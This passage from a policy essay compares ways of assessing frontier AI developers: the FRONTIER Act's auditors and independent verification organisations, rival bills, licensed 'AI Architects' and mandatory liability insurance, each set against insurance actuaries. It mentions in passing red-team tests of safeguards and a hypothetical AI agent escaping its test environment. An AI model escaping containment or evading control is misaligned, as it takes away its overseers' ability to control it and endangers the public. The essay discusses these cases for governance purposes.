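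If the explanation is right, a government can weaken the overseer while the published results improve. The PCAOB's penalties also fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). In January 2026, the British government abandoned audit reforms it had promised since the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, on the grounds that they would cost companies too much (Bloomberg Law, *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses*, 2026). An overseer of AI auditors could face stronger pressure, since AI developers are richer and governments want their products. To protect against this, a separate team could repeat a random sample of audits and publish how often it disagreed.

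### Dividing the work

A government could use both professions, as insurers already do. In the earlier weapon example, professional testers spent 400 hours attacking the developer's safeguards, and the developer used the results to estimate that a capable group had a 25% chance of getting past them. An outside auditor could confirm that the testers worked those hours, that the log included every result and that customers received the same safeguards. The assessor would then decide whether the testing supports the 25% estimate, and combine that figure with estimates of how many groups would try and how much the model would help them.

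This arrangement would make it safer for the assessor to be an employee, because an auditor with no shares in the developer would check the facts behind the estimate. The auditor could also hire a second assessor to make an independent estimate, as an insurer's auditor can use its own actuary.

Each signer may assume the other has checked something that neither has. An auditor might accept the assessor's choice of tests because it looks technical, while the assessor accepts a test log because the company has an auditor. To prevent this, the assessor should list every important figure in the opinion and state whether the auditor has verified it. If the auditor later finds that customers are using a weaker filter than the one tested, the assessor's opinion should lapse the same day.

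## Who would assess AI developers under current bills and proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that six members introduced in July 2026, would divide the work between two kinds of outside assessor. An auditor would check each year whether a large developer follows its own framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a government licence, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and one of its two lead sponsors has since revised it.

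### Which developers the July bill covers

The bill has three tiers. The money tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI | Publish and follow a framework, and have a yearly audit |
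| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI | Retain an IVO |

A company has to meet both the spending and the earnings thresholds. One that had spent $15 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would need an audit but no IVO. If it had earned $40 million, it would need neither, and would not have to publish a framework. A research company funded by investors could therefore build a very dangerous model without any outside check. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if training became much cheaper, the bill would cover fewer of the developers that matter.

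The size threshold for a catastrophic risk is the same as in California's SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving weapons help that isn't publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. An assessor would often have to decide whether a model's advice on a pathogen was already publicly available, for example in a textbook.

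### Checking compliance and judging adequacy

The yearly audit in section 4 resembles an accounting audit. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor needs relevant experience but no licence. The developer must provide access to records, staff and systems, but can ban note-taking or insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

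In the earlier example, a filter had to block 95% of dangerous requests and blocked 97%. The section 4 auditor would report that the developer had complied, while the IVO under section 5 would have to decide whether 95% was enough.

Under the bill, an IVO would accept safeguards if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. The IVO would therefore have to estimate the risk, put a value on the benefits and decide which is greater. No appointed actuary has to make such a judgement. An actuary says whether a reserve is reasonable, and capital rules then determine what happens to the insurer.

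Suppose a model would bring $30 billion in benefits over a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. In the earlier worked example, multiplying the best guesses gave 0.001 catastrophes a year, but the average across the whole range was about 0.007. The model passes if the IVO uses the best guesses, which put the expected harm at $10 billion, and fails if it uses the average, which puts it at $70 billion. The average is the right figure for this comparison. The bill doesn't require the IVO to publish either number, so a reader might never learn that the result depended on the choice.

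The standard also permits more risk from a more useful model. If the benefits were $500 billion, it would allow up to about a 1-in-20 chance of the same catastrophe. Few people would accept that, especially if the benefits went mainly to the developer's customers and the harm to everyone else. Congress or the Under Secretary could stop an IVO from approving such a model by setting a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe.

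### Reports and deadlines

An IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it. Canada's rule on actuaries' warnings, by contrast, gives managers the first chance to respond.

The IVO's lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and complete, and that the IVO was qualified, had no conflicts of interest and followed the regulations. If the report recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe its response. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate, and the developer passes the opinion to the Under Secretary. This opinion is more like an actuary's than the certificate is, because it is a professional judgement about whether the safeguards will be good enough.

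If the length of tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR found in November 2026, it will more than triple in the six months between reports. The bill partly deals with this by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if the IVO decides that new information has invalidated an earlier finding. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

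In the earlier example, a filter is found, nine days before a launch, to block only 31 of 100 disguised requests. If the IVO had accepted the filter in its last report, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report, which could arrive two days before the launch. The developer would then have seven days to reply, by which time customers would have been using the model for five days. Section 5 doesn't require an IVO to approve a model before its release.

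The government could act sooner if the IVO determined that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for a renewable 90 days on a final one. Violating such an order could cost up to $10 million a day. These are substantial powers, but they depend on a private firm being willing to call a client's product an imminent danger. A British actuary must report at a much lower threshold, when there is reason to believe that a significant breach may have occurred.

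### How an IVO differs from an appointed actuary

| | Appointed actuary | IVO under the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who is qualified | A person | An organisation |
| How they qualify | Usually by exams and work experience | The Under Secretary approves a plan of methods and staff |
| Who chooses them | The insurer | The developer |
| Regular report | Usually yearly | At least every six months |
| If the client replaces them | In Britain, Canada and the United States, the regulator can learn of any dispute | Section 5 has no rule |
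| Penalty for bad work | Lawsuits, discipline and loss of the right to sign | Loss of licence, with very few lawsuits |

To get a licence as an IVO, an organisation must submit its proposed tests and methods, explain how it will keep them current and list its staff's technical qualifications. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. Because no individual has to pass an exam, IVOs could start sooner than a new profession could, and they could hire specialists from several fields. An IVO can subcontract part of an assessment, for instance to a biology laboratory, but it remains responsible for the whole report, so somebody has to answer for how the specialists' estimates fit together.

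The weakness is that the partner who signs has no personal licence to lose. If the Under Secretary closed a careless IVO, the partner could join another the next month unless the regulations prevented it. A public register of lead partners, with a power to remove them from it, would add much of the personal accountability that actuaries have, without waiting for an exam to be developed.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence for any of six reasons:

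- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work
- a change compromised its independence
- models it had verified did not have acceptable safeguards
- new technology had made its methods obsolete
- it broke its other duties under section 5

The rule on obsolete methods is a good one, and actuaries have no close equivalent. The rule on inadequate safeguards is harsher than actuarial discipline, which doesn't punish an actuary just because claims cost more than expected. An IVO could lose its licence after honest and competent work, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives IVOs a reason to look hard for problems, but also to recommend every precaution they can think of in case one later matters. If only two or three IVOs exist, the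 Under Secretary may hesitate to close one that a major developer relies on.

The bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Injured people and the families of the dead could sue only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules would be protected. Someone who lost only property could not sue at all. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would take the job, since one judgment could bankrupt any assessor. But the bill goes further than Canadian law, which protects an actuary's good-faith warnings to the regulator, because it also protects an IVO that carelessly gives no warning.

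Letting developers choose their IVO creates another problem. Section 4 forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other or making the fee depend on the result. Section 5 leaves such matters to later regulations. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that an IVO that depends on repeat business will assess developers leniently, and that developers will look for the most lenient one. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated.

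Supporters believe competition will improve standards. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with AI, but competing verifiers can if they are accountable for real-world outcomes. The threat of losing a licence is meant to keep them honest. Weil replies that a government able to catch lenient IVOs would need experts who could second-guess them, and would then have much less reason to outsource the work. This slightly overstates the problem, because repeating one assessment in ten takes fewer experts than doing all ten. But the government would still need some experts, and the July text creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions, as a critic on the forum LessWrong complained in *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

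Other critics object to what the bill leaves out or to how much it would expose. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The July bill is the core of a longer discussion draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The industry group NetChoice had objected that the draft's audits could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But Florida's hurricane commission has shown that inspectors can examine secret code without publishing it.

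### The revised bill and its rivals

Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside auditing and incident reporting. The biggest change is that the revised bill would not override stronger state laws, as *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports. It still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill with Trahan, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, though she says they are still talking.

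Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs, but a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. This would close the gap that lets the faulty filter reach customers, but a slow regulator could also hold up a harmless model.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the developer's own staff, used them. Two Democrats and a Republican wrote the discussion draft, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced their plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Most of these measures would not start for 18 months, a delay that Hashim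 and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem.

Government evaluators don't depend on developers for fees. In comments on a different plan, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Insurance regulators mostly avoid doing every estimate themselves, but they supervise thousands of insurers. But governments would have difficulty hiring enough qualified people and keeping them when developers offer far more money. Government evaluators also work for ministers, who may want a popular product on sale before an election.

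Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which outside evaluators would need no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without a licensing requirement, evaluators could start at once, and small research groups could take part. But a regulator could not respond to poor work by withdrawing an evaluator's licence, and a developer could choose an evaluator with little experience.

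The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also doesn't require outside evaluators to hold a licence. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also use it after a half-hearted search.

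American states have mostly treated an assessment as a defence in court. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards. A 2026 Connecticut law sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from one would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Weil objects to full protection because it leads companies to do only what earns the certificate. A favourable actuarial opinion gives insurers no such legal benefit, since policyholders can still sue over unpaid claims.

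Developers may have outside auditors before any of these bills pass. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### A statutory AI Architect

All these plans rely on organisations or government staff. *Statutory Professions in AI Governance and Their Consequences for Explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes licensing individuals instead. Doctors, engineers and lawyers can do serious harm, so the law makes them qualify, exercise their own judgement and defend it if something goes wrong. The paper proposes a similar profession of "AI Architects". An Architect would sign off an AI system, explain how it works to the people it affects and answer for any harm. The law would protect the Architect from dismissal.

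This proposal is the closest to an appointed actuary, and it is stronger in one respect because it would guarantee the Architect's job. Insurance laws make an actuary's dismissal visible to the regulator but don't prevent it. EU data protection law shows how a guarantee might work, because it forbids a company to dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for carrying out the role. An employer could still get round such a rule by closing the Architect's department, or by letting the post lapse during a reorganisation and citing cost. An AI law would do better to combine the guarantee with a duty to report every departure.

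The Architect's duties are less well suited to assessing catastrophic risk, because the same person would be responsible for keeping the risk of harm low and for signing off the result. An engineer who spent six months designing a filter would then have to decide whether it worked. An insurer's actuary, by contrast, signs an opinion on a reserve that the managers chose, and Equitable Life showed the danger of one person both managing and signing. A developer could avoid this by having one Architect oversee the safeguards and another, who had no part in designing them, sign off.

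Architects would also need models transparent enough to explain, and NiFhaolain and her colleagues expect this to encourage more explainable AI. For a small model that helps a bank decide on loans, an Architect could list the factors that led to a refusal. Nobody can yet explain a frontier model's behaviour that completely, so an Architect who took the duty literally would refuse to sign off on any frontier model, and a government that wanted frontier AI would soon weaken the duty. A more realistic rule would require the signer to explain the evidence about the model's risk, including what nobody understands.

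### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

An IVO or an Architect can lose its licence for being wrong, and Weil wants the assessor to lose money as well. He would require AI developers to buy liability insurance, and the insurer would take over the IVO's role. The insurer could employ the same specialists or hire an outside evaluator. It would lose money on claims if it charged too little for the risk, and lose the customer if it charged too much.

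The insurer would keep monitoring the developer after it sold the policy, because its money would remain at risk. It could refuse to renew unless the developer repaired a safeguard. It would reassess the premium if the developer started a new frontier training run or planned to release a model's weights. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay claims. It could do both without judging whether a model is safe.

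Fire insurers did something similar for electricity in 1894, when they backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they paid when bad wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never chose to use it, so customers put less pressure on developers to be careful. American car insurers are a closer parallel because they cover harm to other people and fund an institute that rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

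The history of insurance only partly supports Weil's argument. Insurers had billions of dollars at stake before Hurricane Andrew, yet they believed that no hurricane could cost them more than $7 billion. Long-term care insurers also stood to lose from their own mistakes, yet for years most of them greatly overestimated how many customers would drop their policies. An insurer with money at risk has a reason to be accurate, but it still needs claims or other evidence to learn from. Weil acknowledges that bearing risk isn't sufficient, and wants developers to share the cost of claims and insurers to hold enough capital.

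Insurers would learn the risk more slowly because there are few AI developers. Suppose one insurer covers five developers, and each has a 2% chance a year of causing a $1 billion claim. The insurer's claims would average $100 million a year, but it would pay nothing in about nine years out of ten and have a better than one-in-three chance of going ten years without a claim. After such a decade, a rival might offer half the premium, and nobody could prove that price too low.

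Insurers would have some precedents to draw on. Weil points out that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had much loss history. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, some underwriters at Lloyd's of London cover losses from chatbot errors, and some cyber policies now include fraud that uses deepfakes. These AI policies mostly cover ordinary commercial losses, for which an insurer can build up claims experience.

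Other insurers are limiting their exposure. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds one to a general liability policy doesn't pay for injury or damage that generative AI causes. A law requiring developers to buy insurance would therefore have to specify which harms the policy must cover. Otherwise a developer could comply by buying a cheap policy that covered mistaken refunds but excluded harm from weapons.

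### The losses that premiums leave out

Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks. Suppose the law requires a developer to carry $20 billion of cover, and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the insurer can't lose more than $20 billion, so it needs to charge only about $20 million for this risk. Safeguards that halved the probability would cut the expected harm by $5 billion a year but the premium by only $10 million. If the safeguards cost $100 million, the developer would save money by doing without them.

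Raising the required cover would help a little, but private insurers could never cover the largest losses. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. For losses too large to insure, he wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable if those are false, with some direct public oversight kept in place. This disclosure would be much like an actuarial opinion, since its value would depend on the assessor's honesty and skill rather than on the insurer's money.

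He also argues that many of the precautions that reduce ordinary claims also make a catastrophe less likely. This is plausible for cyberattacks and loss of control. An insurer that wants fewer claims for stolen data will demand better security, which also makes a model's weights harder to steal, and closer monitoring of AI agents catches both small and large accidents. The argument is much less plausible for biological weapons. A filter that blocks questions about making a virus more infectious prevents almost no everyday claims, so an insurer would have little reason to pay for testing it.

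Other forms of liability could cover some of the larger losses. The Price-Anderson Act requires all American nuclear operators to contribute after a serious accident at any reactor. A similar rule would give AI developers a reason to care about each other's safety. But if five developers each had to pay $50 billion, they would cover only 2.5% of a $10 trillion loss. The government could cover more, as it does for terrorism, although that would mostly help victims afterwards.

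Weil suggests making developers pay for near misses. If an AI agent escaped its test environment, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be $1 billion. A court could order the developer to pay that amount in punitive damages, which a large company could afford. Developers would face this threat before anyone died, but they would also have a reason to hide near misses. The court would also need someone to estimate the chance of harm, because the damages would fall from $1 billion to $1 million if the chance had been 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000.
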